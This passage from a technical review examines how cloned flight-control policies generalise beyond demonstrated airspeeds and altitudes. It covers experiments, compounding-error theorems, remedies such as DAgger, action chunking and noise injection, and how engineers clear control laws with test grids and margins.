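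The team also measured how close the clone came to the waypoints it reached, compared with the human pilot. With no F-22 data, the clone's average distance was 1.19 times the human's. After training on a quarter of the data, it was 2.42 times the human's, although the clone reached three times as many waypoints. The measure left out every waypoint the clone missed, so it made the worst version look better than the improved one. Luotsinen and colleagues caution that the distances varied widely and that there were too few flights to draw firm conclusions.

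### Higher, faster and in worse weather

The best result outside a clone's demonstrated airspeed and altitude comes from a simulated Boeing 787. In *Autonomous flight cycles and extreme landings of airliners beyond the current limits*, Baomar and Bentley (2021) trained their Intelligent Autopilot System on a single flight from London Heathrow to Birmingham. An airline captain with more than 9,000 hours of experience flew the route at a cruising altitude of 10,000 feet and 240 knots.

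The captain flew the take-off by hand, then engaged the aircraft's standard autopilot for the climb, cruise and most of the descent, so the system learned those phases from another autopilot. He took over again at about 1,500 feet to land.

Baomar and Bentley had the system hold altitudes of 4,000, 14,000 and 32,000 feet at speeds from 220 to 340 knots. Its average altitude was within a foot of the target each time. It also held speeds of 230, 320 and 350 knots at altitudes between 10,000 and 30,000 feet, with an average error of less than a tenth of a knot.

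The system probably managed this because its designers divided the task among 22 small networks, each with a narrow job. To hold altitude, one network sets the desired rate of climb based on the difference between the actual and desired altitudes. A second adjusts the elevator trim based on the difference between the actual and desired rates of climb.

Neither of these networks receives the altitude or airspeed itself. If the aircraft is 500 feet too low, the first network gets the same input at 32,000 feet as at 10,000, so a new cruising altitude does not necessarily produce unfamiliar inputs. The approach works as long as the aircraft responds to the trim in roughly the same way at both altitudes.

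A network without airspeed as an input also cannot reduce its trim commands in fast flight, as a gain-scheduled autopilot would. The system oscillated when holding altitude or a rate of climb. Baomar and Bentley suspect this happened because one trim network handled both tasks. Airspeed may also have contributed. The published standard deviation of the climb rate was 57 feet per minute in a descent at 230 knots and 113 in a climb at 310 knots. But the faster climbs and descents were also steeper, so these tests cannot separate the effect of airspeed from that of steepness.

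The system also landed in simulated weather far worse than anything in a routine flight. In a 50-knot crosswind with gusts to 70 knots, wind shear and strong turbulence, it stayed lined up with the runway on all 10 approaches. An earlier version did so on 4 of 10, and the standard autopilot disengaged every time. Baomar and Bentley then changed the wind direction and reduced the turbulence so that the standard autopilot would stay engaged. Their system stayed lined up on all 20 approaches, and the standard autopilot did so on 5 of 20.

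An approach counted as a success if the aircraft stayed within 0.05 degrees of the runway's centreline. This criterion does not measure how hard the aircraft touched down or whether it was pointing along the runway when it did. In a steady 50-knot crosswind, an aircraft flying at 150 knots must point about 19 degrees into the wind to follow the centreline, then straighten up by touchdown.

The captain reviewed the landings and rated the system's flying as intermediate by human standards. He gave 38 knots as an example of a crosswind limit for human pilots and noted that such limits sometimes reflect how controllable the aircraft is. He wanted to try the system in a full-motion simulator. A simulated 787 may be least accurate in weather that airlines avoid, because there would be few real landings to compare it with.

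### Predicting commands without flying

Some researchers have scored clones only on how well they predict a pilot's commands. *Autonomous Pop-Up Attack Maneuver Using Imitation Learning* (Dantas, 2024) used 30 simulator flights by one Brazilian Air Force pilot. In a pop-up attack, the aircraft climbs rapidly to engage a target and then dives to avoid return fire. An LSTM network predicted the pilot's pitch, roll and throttle inputs, accounting for about 73 per cent of their variation in the test data.

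Dantas takes this as confirmation that the model generalises, but the test data came from the same pilot flying the same manoeuvre, and the paper reports no flight in which the network controlled the aircraft. The network's inputs also included latitude and longitude. If all 30 attacks were flown in one area, it could have learned to associate commands with locations, and an identical attack elsewhere would give it unfamiliar inputs.

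A follow-up by Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2025), *Autonomous Aircraft Tactical Pop-Up Attack Using Imitation and Generative Learning*, compared three kinds of network and added synthetic data from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate new examples resembling the recordings. The synthetic data could fill small gaps between the pilot's flights, but it could not reliably show what the pilot would do at a much lower airspeed, because the autoencoder learned only from those flights.

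Prediction accuracy may be a poor guide to how well a clone flies, as the failed missions in *Aero-VPA* showed. The researchers investigated why those clones had failed by replacing one input at a time with the same input from a different moment in the recordings. Replacing the previous command changed the clone's next command by 0.85 m/s, whereas replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by only 0.01 m/s.

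The clone in *Aero-VPA* had learned to repeat its last command. Repetition gives excellent scores on recordings because an expert's command barely changes from one frame to the next, but the clone made almost no use of where it was or where it needed to go. When the researchers withheld the previous command, the clone copied the aircraft's measured velocity instead.

### Obstacle courses and real landings

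The clone in *PILOT* controlled its simulated aircraft in 100 flights through each of three obstacle courses. In the densest course, the fixed-wing version succeeded 98 times, while the planner it imitated succeeded every time. The planner was meant to keep 2 metres from obstacles, but it could give up some of that distance for an easier path. On successful flights through the densest course, the closest approach averaged 1.65 metres for the clone and 1.68 for the planner, so the clone had also copied the planner's reduced margins.

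These flights did not test how the clone would perform if the aerodynamics changed, because the fixed-wing simulation moves the aircraft at its ground speed in the direction it is heading, without modelling lift, drag, stalls or wind.

The team tested a wider range of obstacles with a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors. The quadrotor's cloned policy never failed among upright cylinders at moderate density, but its success rate fell to 91 per cent when the team tilted the cylinders by up to 30 degrees, and to 83 per cent in a course with narrow gaps. The planner, which knew exactly where the obstacles were, completed every flight among the tilted cylinders and through the narrow gaps. The team reports no fixed-wing flights in either setting, so it is unknown whether the fixed-wing policy would have the same weakness.

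*FalconWing* tested its landing policy on a real aircraft, a 150-gram model in an indoor arena. A human pilot flew it to a point about 20 metres from the runway and 1.5 metres above the ground, then switched control to the policy. The policy landed on the runway in eight of ten attempts. Before both failures, the pilot had handed over the aircraft with its nose pointing steeply down, and its camera video had flickered.

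The researchers estimated where each attempt had begun and repeated all ten in their simulator, where the policy landed every time, including from the two starting positions where the real aircraft had failed. The simulator also somewhat underestimated the policy's error in successful landings, as its average distance from the centreline was 37 centimetres in simulation and 51 centimetres in the eight successful real landings.

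The steep attitude and the flickering video occurred together, so it is hard to tell which caused the failures. The researchers built their flight model from recordings of human-piloted landings, and it leaves out effects such as sideslip. They tested curved approaches and different starting heights only in simulation, because the arena was too small to fly them safely.

### What each team tested

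The table compares the main experiments. All of them took place in simulation except the *FalconWing* landings.

| Experiment | Source of demonstrations | Conditions in the training data | Conditions tested | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas and colleagues | 25 amateur pilots | Three aerobatic manoeuvres at full throttle | Five runs per policy from similar starts | One policy started only near 200 knots |
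| Shukla | Conventional autopilot | One racetrack at 300 ft and 51 ft/s | The same racetrack | Plain clone lost control after 16 seconds; sequential DAgger did not learn the full lap |
| Luotsinen and colleagues | Human pilot | Five-waypoint course in a Gripen | The same course in an F-22 | Missed 80% of waypoints before retraining |
| Baomar and Bentley | One airline flight, partly on autopilot | Cruise at 10,000 ft and 240 knots | 4,000 to 32,000 ft, 220 to 350 knots, severe weather | Oscillation in altitude and climb rate |
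| Dantas | 30 flights by one pilot | Pop-up attacks | Prediction of recorded commands | Did not fly the aircraft |
| *PILOT*, fixed-wing | Planner with full knowledge of obstacles | Obstacle courses at constant altitude | Three new courses at constant altitude | 2 of 100 flights in the densest course |
| *FalconWing* | Conventional controller | Simulated landings with mild control noise | Ten real indoor landings | Two landings, both after a steep nose-down handover |

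## Why does imitation error grow once the aircraft leaves the demonstrated states?

Shukla's first clone matched the autopilot's recorded commands almost perfectly in a prediction test, but in flight it lost control after 16 seconds. This can happen because the policy encounters different states in flight than in the prediction test.

A prediction test uses only states recorded while the expert was flying. If the clone pulls the elevator slightly too far, the error is small and the next state in the test is still on the expert's path. In flight, the same pull raises the nose and puts the aircraft in a state slightly different from any the expert reached. The clone's command there may be a little worse, which can push the aircraft further from the expert's path.

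A cloned policy's actions affect its future inputs, and Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this makes errors compound. Most supervised learning avoids this problem because a program's outputs don't affect its later inputs. Mislabeling one photograph, for example, does not change which photograph the program receives next, so its error rate on held-out photographs is a fair guide to its error rate in use.

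### Counting the clone's mistakes

Ross and Bagnell found that a clone's extra cost can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a flight has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the clone chooses a different action from the expert with probability p in the states that the expert visits. Then

clone's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²p

The square comes from assuming that the clone never recovers from a mistake. At each of T steps, the clone makes a mistake with probability p, and a mistake can spoil up to T steps. For a flight of 500 steps with p = 1/10,000, the bound allows an extra cost of 25 out of a possible 500. Doubling the flight to 1,000 steps raises this to 100. Many clones do better than the bound, but Ross and colleagues point to problems in which the cost does grow this fast.

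They designed DAgger to make the growth linear. Its guarantee has the form

clone's cost ≤ expert's cost + uTp′ + a constant

Here p′ is the error rate of the best single policy on the states the learner reached during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert flies from then on.

In an aircraft, u depends on where the mistake happens. At 15,000 feet, a good pilot can correct a clumsy pull on the stick within a few seconds, so u is small. Close to the ground or to a stall, the pilot may be unable to save the aircraft, so u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than the one for ordinary cloning.

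The guarantee also requires recording the expert's command in every state the learner visits, which Confidence-DAgger does not always do. The number of training rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, which could mean hundreds of rounds for a 500-step flight. Finally, the proof assumes a strongly convex loss, roughly a bowl with a single lowest point, and a neural network's loss does not have that shape. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition, where it outperformed earlier methods.

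### What happens to a small error over 500 steps?

Counting mistakes works when actions are discrete, like moves in a game, but an elevator deflection is continuous, so a clone will almost never match the expert's value exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which the average error shrinks towards zero as data accumulates, but the learner is still slightly wrong everywhere. Its mistake rate is therefore 1, and the cloning bound on extra cost is T², which is useless because the total cost cannot exceed T.

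For continuous commands, the important question is how large the errors become. A simple model is

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + ε

where e(t) is the aircraft's distance from the expert's path at step t, in whatever variable matters. The clone adds a new error ε at each step. The factor a describes what the aircraft and policy together do to the existing error: they shrink it if a is below 1 and enlarge it if a is above 1. Starting from zero error, the model gives these results:

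| Steps | a = 0.98 | a = 1 | a = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32ε | 50ε | 85ε |
| 100 | 43ε | 100ε | 312ε |
| 250 | 50ε | 250ε | 7,000ε |
| 500 | 50ε | 500ε | 998,000ε |

With a = 0.98, the error settles near 50ε, where the 2 per cent removed at each step equals the new error. With a = 1.02, it reaches about a million ε. A real aircraft would have left controlled flight long before that, and the model would no longer apply.

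The clone makes the same error ε in every column, so all three cases would score the same on a prediction test. A short flight would not separate them well either, because after 50 steps (one second at 50 commands per second) the errors at a = 0.98 and a = 1.02 differ by less than a factor of three.

### How airspeed can change the factor

The same policy can have a = 0.98 at one airspeed and a = 1.02 at another. Suppose an expert cruises at 600 ft/s, holding altitude with the elevator and hardly touching the throttle. A clone learns to do the same. Near that speed, an aircraft that slows a little has less drag, so its unchanged thrust brings it back to 600 ft/s.

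Below the minimum-drag speed, this effect reverses. A slower aircraft needs a higher angle of attack to stay level, and the drag from producing lift rises by more than the other drag falls. If the throttle stays fixed, the aircraft keeps slowing.

A hypothetical jet has a minimum-drag speed of 300 ft/s, a best lift-to-drag ratio of 10, and thrust that does not vary with speed. The standard drag formula gives a, the factor that multiplies an airspeed error each second, as about 0.98 at 600 ft/s and 1.02 at 220 ft/s. If the clone makes the same slight throttle error at both speeds, taking 0.01 ft/s off the airspeed every second, the aircraft flying at 600 ft/s ends up 0.5 ft/s too slow. At 220 ft/s, it is 20 ft/s too slow after a little over three minutes and may be about to stall.

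Errors can also grow because a policy corrects too strongly. For example, its elevator response might remove 65 per cent of a pitch error in each step at 600 ft/s and 20,000 feet, which makes the factor a equal to 0.35. At 900 ft/s and 10,000 feet, the elevator is about 3.1 times as powerful. If nothing else changed, the same response would remove 203 per cent of the error, leaving a slightly larger error in the opposite direction. The factor would then be −1.03, and the nose would swing up and down, slightly further each step.

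These are simplified models with one variable. In a real aircraft, errors in pitch, speed and altitude affect one another, so an engineer would replace the scalar *a* with a matrix and look at its eigenvalues.

### Can a clone destabilise a stable aircraft?

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that imitation errors can grow even in a system that is already stable. Their system looks very easy to imitate. If two copies of it start in slightly different states and receive the same commands, the difference between them shrinks exponentially, and the effect of a small difference in commands also dies away. The system stays stable when the expert controls it, and the expert's commands change smoothly with the state and contain no noise.

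Even under these conditions, in some systems a smooth, deterministic clone's error grows exponentially with the number of steps H. Its error in use is at least a constant times 1.05^H times the smallest training error a good algorithm could achieve, up to a ceiling that depends on how sharply the policy can respond to a change in state. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps. Adding the same random noise to the clone's commands in every state does not help.

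The result holds for any training method that uses only the expert's recordings and produces a policy of this type, including behaviour cloning and more elaborate methods designed to infer the expert's goals.

The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. The demonstrations from both look the same because neither expert ever moves in the direction where the systems differ. Each expert's policy stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other. The recordings alone therefore don't show which system the learner will have to control.

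A simplified version has one variable:

x(t+1) = ξρ·x(t) + u(t)

Here x is the error, u is the command, ρ is slightly greater than 1, and ξ is either +1 or −1. The learner does not know which. If the policy responds in proportion to the error, with u = kx, it multiplies the error by k + ρ in one system and by k − ρ in the other. These two numbers are more than 2 apart, so at least one has a magnitude above 1. With ρ = 1.02, choosing k = −1.02 removes the error in a single step if ξ is +1. If ξ is −1, the error more than doubles at every step. (The one-variable version is unstable when left alone. The full proof needs more variables to make both systems stable.)

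One aircraft at two airspeeds resembles the pair of systems that Simchowitz and colleagues describe, although they do not discuss aircraft. A policy that fits recordings made at 600 ft/s and stabilises the aircraft at that speed might destabilise it at 900 ft/s.

They also trained policies on the system from their proof. As training went on, the ordinary clone's error fell on held-out demonstrations but rose in use. The system was stable without commands, and over a long run every learned policy did worse than sending none. The ordinary clone did worst. A diffusion policy, which produces commands by gradually refining random noise, did better, and better still when it issued several commands at a time.

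### Unstable aircraft and well-spread demonstrations

The result is worse if the system may be unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that for some such systems, every method that learns only from recordings has an error that grows like 2^H until it reaches its maximum possible value, even if the method produces random policies or policies that remember the whole flight.

However, the proof requires many state variables. The number of steps in the task can be no more than ½e^(d/8), where d is the number of state variables. A 500-step flight would need at least 56 variables. With the twelve motion variables that Goktas Sever and colleagues recorded for their F-16, the theorem covers a flight of two steps.

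This limit matters because, in a system with few variables, a policy with memory can sometimes identify the system it is controlling. In the one-variable example, it could calculate ξ from how the error responds to its first command and correct properly from then on. Engineers call this adaptive control. The theorem about smooth clones assumes a policy with no memory, so it does not cover the F-16 clone either, because that clone uses a 50-sample history.

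Simchowitz and colleagues also show that ordinary behaviour cloning works if the expert's states are spread out enough, even when the system is unstable if left alone. The clone's error in use is then at most the training error multiplied by a factor that grows in proportion to H, plus a small term for the thinly covered edges of the data. The result requires data that vary in every direction of the state space, with a density that has no abrupt changes over nearly all the region they cover. The expert must also stabilise the system, and both expert and clone must respond smoothly.

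A skilled pilot's recordings tend to cover too narrow a range of states. The better the pilot holds 600 ft/s, the less the recordings show about what to do at 590. The 25 amateurs in Freitas and colleagues' experiment probably covered a wider range than one expert would have, and keeping only their steadiest flights would have narrowed that range.

### Does an inner control loop solve the problem?

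Many modern aircraft have an inner control loop, which moves the control surfaces to achieve the rotation rate or attitude the pilot requests. A clone that sends its requests to this loop does not have to keep the aircraft's rotation stable by itself. The theorem about unstable systems then has little bearing on pitch, roll and yaw, but the theorem about smooth clones could still apply, because it assumes a stable system.

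An inner loop also does not correct some errors. If the clone's requests leave the aircraft climbing one degree too steeply at 750 ft/s, it gains about 13 feet every second, or 785 feet in a minute, even while the loop holds its attitude perfectly. This is the a = 1 column in the table above. The clone still has to correct altitude, heading and often airspeed.

The clone may also replace the aircraft's inner control loop. Goktas Sever and colleagues' policy replaced the controller that had stabilized the aircraft's rotation, so it had no separate loop to contain its errors.

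Both negative theorems describe the worst case. They show that imitation fails on some systems, but it may work far better on an ordinary transport aircraft. The theorems also assume that the learner has only the recordings to learn from. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner given the system's dynamics could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable, although the search might take an impractical amount of computation. Aircraft designers do have aerodynamic models and can use them to check whether errors grow at a given airspeed, but behaviour cloning does not use such a model unless someone adds it.

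The theorems show that a clone can be unstable even when the aircraft and the expert are stable and the training error is tiny.

### Issuing several commands at once

One remedy is for the policy to observe the aircraft's state less often. Robotics researchers widely use *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts a sequence of commands from a single state and carries out all or part of it before observing the state again. This seems a strange way to improve control, since the policy cannot correct errors while it carries out a chunk.

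Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain why executing actions in chunks, without reacting in between, can work. If the system is stable by itself, errors shrink during the chunk, whereas an imperfect clone that reacts at every step might enlarge them. They prove that with long enough chunks, the squared error in flight is at most a constant multiple of the squared error on the demonstrations, however long the flight is.

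The minimum number of steps the policy must fly without new observations depends on how quickly the system settles. If errors shrink by 2 per cent per step, that minimum is about 50 multiplied by the logarithm of a number that depends on the system and policy. If the logarithm were 2, the policy would have to fly for 100 steps, or two seconds at 50 commands per second, without being able to respond to a gust.

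The guarantee does not hold if the system is unstable without feedback. Zhang and colleagues found that chunking raised success rates in a difficult simulated robot-arm task, where a low-level controller tracked the requested positions and kept the arm stable. Chunking made performance much worse in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with no such controller. A clone that sends attitude requests to a good inner loop is more like the arm, while one that moves the elevator of an unstable fighter is more like HalfCheetah.

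Two papers from 2026 question how much of chunking's success is due to stability. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares chunking with a *delayed policy*, which issues one command at a time but bases it on what the robot observed several steps earlier. The table shows success rates for simulated robot arms with the best chunk length or delay.

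| Test | Single-step policy | Chunked policy | Delayed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 household and tabletop tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| Tool Hang (a precise assembly task) | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% |

On Libero-90, the delay alone gave all the benefit of chunking. Lazzati and colleagues argue that an older observation is more like the training data because the robot had strayed less at that point. Human demonstrators also react late or pause, and a person's command was easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier. Sammut and colleagues allowed for the same kind of lag in their 1992 flight clones. On Tool Hang, the delay alone did not give the full benefit. The researchers attribute the rest to the variety of time lags that a chunked policy learns, which makes it behave like an average of several policies.

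They also proved that a single-step clone's error can grow like 2^H over H steps in a system that does not itself amplify errors. A state error affects the next state both directly and through the policy's command, so it can double at each step. With chunks or delays of k steps, the growth is at most about (k+1)^(H/k). For a 500-step task with k = 10, this lowers the worst case from roughly 10^150 to 10^52, which is still too large to provide practical assurance.

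In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) used twelve simulated robot-arm tasks to test whether the deviation caused by a small error in one command grew or shrank. Over 24 steps without feedback, no more than 5.5 per cent of the states in any data set were clearly stable, and states where the error clearly grew were more common in nearly every case. Letting the policy react at every step often slowed the growth but rarely made the error shrink.

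Most states were neither clearly stable nor clearly unstable. Goyal put a state in one of these groups only if the error, at its measured rate, halved or doubled over 24 steps. This excludes growth factors between about 0.97 and 1.03 per step, even though over 500 steps a factor of 1.02 makes an error about 20,000 times larger and a factor of 0.98 shrinks it to almost nothing. The measured rate also depended on the number of steps. In one lifting task, errors grew quickly at first and then levelled off, so the share of clearly unstable states fell from 70 per cent when measured over 8 steps to 21 per cent over 24.

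Neither paper's experiments involved an aircraft, and a delay that helps a robot arm can make a fast-responding aircraft oscillate. However, Goyal's method would be easy to use in a flight simulator, where an engineer could disturb one elevator command at each airspeed and altitude on a test grid and look for the conditions where the error starts to grow.

### Recording how the expert recovers

Another approach is to give the clone examples of recovery. Zhang and colleagues studied the method used in *FalconWing*, which adds random noise to the expert's controls during flight but records the expert's commands without the noise.

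This kind of noise enters through the controls, as the clone's errors do, so it pushes the aircraft most in the directions in which those errors would grow fastest. Zhang and colleagues proved that, with this noise, the squared error in flight is at most the squared training error times a factor proportional to the length of the flight. The result holds even if the aircraft is unstable by itself, provided the expert stabilises it, but the dynamics and the policies must be smooth and the noise must not be too large.

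One recommendation is to mix noisy flights with ordinary ones, since a clone trained only on noisy flights may not learn the expert's normal path accurately. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the method performed about as well as DAgger, even though all its data was collected before training. Recording the noisy commands as if the expert had intended them ruined the policy.

Because a gust pushes the whole aircraft, it can produce a combination of sideslip, vertical speed and angle of attack that small random control movements would rarely create. The proof covers only errors that the clone itself introduces, so it does not apply to such a gust.

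Hsiao, Tagliabue and colleagues (2025), in *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots*, dealt with outside disturbances by simulating them. Their robot weighs 750 milligrams and beats its wings 330 times a second. The expert was a *model-predictive controller*, which repeatedly uses a model of the robot to plan the best commands for the next few moments. It was too slow to run during flight, so the team trained a small network to imitate it:

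1. They planned a path that left some of the robot's force and torque in reserve.
2. They simulated the expert following this path under many random disturbances. From these runs they estimated a *tube*, the region around the path in which the robot should stay.
3. They sampled extra states throughout the tube. Solving the expert's planning problem for each one would have taken too long, so they calculated how its command changes with a small change in state and used this to estimate the others.
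4. They trained the network on all these examples, then refined it with a few rounds of DAgger.

The real robot reached 197 cm/s and performed ten somersaults in 11 seconds. In a wind of 160 cm/s, it completed a course with sharp turns on all five flights. Its average position error was 4.6 cm, 58.5 per cent more than in still air. It also completed the course when the team introduced errors of 33 per cent into the conversion from commands to wing forces.

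This is the best flight evidence for any of these remedies, because the team tested the clone on real hardware under disturbances they had chosen. It does not show how the clone behaves outside the tube, where the system switches to another controller. Hsiao and colleagues acknowledge that the network's response is hard to guarantee beyond its training data. The tube is an estimate from random simulations, so an untried disturbance could push the robot out of it.

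### Why the remedies do not reach new flight conditions

The remedies make different demands on the expert and on the engineer's knowledge of the aircraft.

| Remedy | What it needs from the expert | Need for a simulator | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | The correct command in every state the clone reaches | Usually, because early clones may crash | The expert can recover from the clone's mistakes |
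| Action chunking | Existing recordings | None for training | The aircraft is stable without feedback |
| Noise injection | New flights with disturbed controls | Advisable, for safety | The expert stabilises the aircraft, and its response is smooth |
| Tube sampling | A controller whose commands can be calculated for any state | Essential | The simulated disturbances resemble the real ones |

A human pilot can provide the data for noise injection by flying a simulator with slightly disturbed controls. Tube sampling would be almost impossible with a human expert, because nobody can calculate how a pilot's command would change with a small change in airspeed. Chunking is the only one of these remedies that can be used with old recordings of a pilot who is no longer available.

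The proofs for DAgger, chunking and noise injection guarantee nothing at an airspeed the expert never flew. They all assume that the clone starts from the same range of states as the training flights and controls the same system, and they limit how much the training error can grow. At a new airspeed, the clone's first command may already be badly wrong, and the training error doesn't measure how wrong it is.

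The data these methods add also lies close to the original flights. Random elevator movements might change the pitch by a few degrees, but they will not take an aircraft from 600 to 900 ft/s. A tube around a Split-S that starts at 750 ft/s covers the deviations that the simulated disturbances cause, but a start at 900 ft/s would normally be far outside it.

An engineer can use DAgger to add a new airspeed to the demonstration envelope by starting some training flights at that airspeed and having the expert supply the commands. Extra weight or ice on the wings would be harder to add, because the engineer would need training flights with different amounts of each at every airspeed where they might matter.

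## How much does a passed test grid prove, and what does it miss?

A policy that passes every test on a grid has flown safely from those starting conditions in that simulator. Extending the result to the conditions in between requires an argument, and engineers have long needed such arguments for conventional autopilots. A control law is the set of formulas that turns stick movements and sensor readings into control deflections. Engineers call the process of showing that a control law is safe before anyone flies it *clearance*.

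### How engineers clear a conventional control law

From 1999 to 2002, the Group for Aeronautical Research and Technology in Europe (GARTEUR) compared ways of clearing fighter control laws, none of which were learned. The book *Advanced Techniques for Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (Fielding, Varga and colleagues, 2002) collects the results.

*New Analysis Techniques for Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (Selier, Fielding and colleagues, 2004) describes the engineers' main task as finding the region of the flight envelope where the aircraft is safe to fly. They calculate how far the aircraft is from instability at many combinations of Mach number, altitude and angle of attack. They repeat the calculation with different masses and centres of gravity, and with different aerodynamic coefficients, because wind tunnels measure those coefficients only approximately. They also add errors to the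 airspeed and altitude readings that the controller uses to schedule its gains.

Two margins measure the distance from instability. The *gain margin* is how much stronger or weaker the response to the controls could become before the aircraft went unstable. The *phase margin* is how much extra lag the control loop could tolerate, as a fraction of one oscillation. *µ-Tools for the Clearance of Flight Control Laws*, by Bates, Mannchen and colleagues, gives typical requirements of 6 decibels (a factor of two) and 35 degrees (about a tenth of a second for a one-second oscillation). When engineers have already allowed for uncertainty in the aircraft's parameters, the required gain margin falls to 4.5 decibels, a factor of about 1.7.

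That is also roughly how much more effective the F-16's elevator is at the fast, low corner of Goktas Sever and colleagues' grid than at its centre. If nothing else changed, a clone with a gain margin of 4.5 decibels at the centre would have no margin left at that corner unless it reduced its elevator commands as dynamic pressure rose. An engineer could check the margin near each trim condition by replacing the network with its local slopes, which act like ordinary gains. Tracking error is a poor substitute for this check because a policy can follow its reference closely while close to instability.

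Margins describe only small movements around a steady state, so engineers also simulate violent manoeuvres. For one GARTEUR fighter, they simulated pulling the stick fully back, once over three seconds and once almost instantly, and checked whether the aircraft exceeded 29 degrees angle of attack or 7 g.

The usual method saves time by testing only the highest and lowest value of each uncertain quantity. Bates and colleagues checked this shortcut on a Harrier model with a method that treats each quantity as a continuous range. At three of seven flight conditions, the worst combination was not at the extremes. At one of these, the worst centre of gravity and moment of inertia were both near the middle of their ranges, so the usual method had made the aircraft look safer than it was.

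### A worse condition between the grid points

The same thing can happen with airspeed and altitude. In *Flight Control System Validation Using Global Nonlinear Optimisation Algorithms*, Forssell and Hydén tested a controller meant to limit the angle of attack and load of ADMIRE, a simulated fighter. Each 15-second test combined abrupt sideways and fore-and-aft stick movements, a sequence Saab devised to check whether its Gripen fighter was prone to losing control.

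They first flew the aircraft on a grid of five Mach numbers and six altitudes, then used two search algorithms to look for the highest angle of attack. A *genetic algorithm* keeps the worst cases found so far and combines and alters them to make new ones. *Simulated annealing* starts with large random changes and gradually makes the search more selective.

| Quantities varied | Method | Simulations | Highest angle of attack |
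|---|---|---|---|
| Mach number and altitude | Grid | 30 | 22.5° |
| Mach number and altitude | Genetic algorithm | 731 | 22.8° |
| The same, plus five aircraft parameters | Grid | 2,160 | 30.1° |
| The same, plus five aircraft parameters | Genetic algorithm | 737 | 33.3° |
| The same, plus five aircraft parameters | Simulated annealing | 392 | 33.2° |
| All 16 quantities | Simulated annealing | 716 | 38.0° |

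With seven quantities varying, the genetic algorithm found a worse case than the grid in about a third as many simulations. The two worst cases had the same values for all five aircraft parameters and differed only in flight condition. The genetic algorithm's was at Mach 0.44 and 2,231 metres, and the grid's was at Mach 0.40 and 3,000 metres. The grid's neighbouring points were at Mach 0.4 and 0.5 and at 2,000 and 3,000 metres, so the worse case lay between them.

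The highest value, 38.0 degrees, came from a search that also varied quantities the grid had held fixed. Forssell and Hydén attribute most of the increase to errors in the Mach sensor. They allowed errors of up to 0.04, which at Mach 0.4 is 10 per cent of the airspeed and about 20 per cent of the dynamic pressure. A clone that gets its airspeed from a sensor could have the same problem, because a sensor error would make it issue commands suited to a different flight condition, and a finer grid of true airspeeds would not reveal this.

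### When can an engineer interpolate?

Engineers still interpolate between test points, which is reasonable for conventional control laws. They know what the controller does between two points because they wrote the gain table and the rule for interpolating it. An aircraft's response also usually changes gradually with airspeed and altitude, except near a stall or the speed of sound. So if two neighbouring points have large margins, the points between them probably do too.

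This reasoning can be made exact. Suppose a test measures a margin m, such as the gap between the highest angle of attack reached and the limit. If the result changes by at most L for each unit of distance from the test point, the policy is safe within a distance

r = m / L

Suppose an aircraft's angle peaks at 24 degrees in a test at 750 ft/s, and the limit is 30 degrees. If the peak changes by at most 0.1 degrees per ft/s of airspeed, the aircraft stays within the limit from 690 to 810 ft/s.

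Altitude uses up some of the same margin. On a grid with steps of 50 ft/s and 500 feet, the middle of each cell is 25 ft/s and 250 feet from the nearest test point. If the peak also changes by up to 0.004 degrees per foot of altitude, every test point needs a margin of

25 × 0.1 + 250 × 0.004 = 3.5 degrees

If the F-16 team's 56 runs covered seven airspeeds at four evenly spaced altitudes, the required margin would be about 9 degrees. Each further variable adds a term to that margin. On the ADMIRE model, the actual peak was 3.2 degrees higher than the worst point of the seven-variable grid, so a margin of 3 degrees would have been too small.

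L is hard to find. An engineer can compare neighbouring tests to see how quickly the results change, but that gives only a minimum value for L. If the aircraft reaches 24 degrees at both 700 and 750 ft/s, the measured change is zero, though there could be a sharp peak at 725 ft/s.

An engineer can calculate an upper limit on how fast a neural network's output changes with its input by multiplying together the largest amplification of each layer. Marquis and Farhood (2026), in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a drone controller's hypernetwork, the part that adjusts the main network when a control surface jams. The controller had learned by trial and error, not by imitation. In four versions of one design, the limit ranged from 3.7 to 28.4, and versions with lower limits generally flew better.

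Such a limit restricts how much the network's output can change, but the margin argument needs a limit on how much the whole flight can change. Suppose errors shrink in flight, but the engineer can prove only that they grow by no more than 2 per cent per step. Over 500 steps, that bound allows errors to grow about 20,000-fold, so a margin of 100 ft/s would guarantee safety only within 0.005 ft/s of the tested airspeed, even though the policy might be safe across the whole grid.

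A useful L may also not exist. Two aircraft can start from almost identical conditions and end thousands of feet apart if one narrowly avoids a stall and the other just enters one.

### How many combinations are there?

Suppose an engineer starts with the F-16 grid's 147 combinations of airspeed and altitude, and also wants to vary weight, centre of gravity, air temperature, gust strength, sensor delay and airspeed-sensor error, with five values of each. That makes

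147 × 5⁶ = 2,296,875 flights

Testing only the two extremes of each variable would cut this to 9,408, but the worst case may lie between them, as the Harrier study showed.

Varga's *Optimisation-Based Clearance*, from the GARTEUR project, reports that checking one fighter's pitch stability took up to 13,056 calculations, covering 408 flight conditions with five uncertain parameters, each at two extremes. Roll and yaw had six parameters, which doubled the number to 26,112. Using the full list of roll and yaw parameters would have multiplied that by about 500. A search over the full list took about 50,000 calculations for one of the control loops and revealed many unsafe points that the smaller grid had passed.

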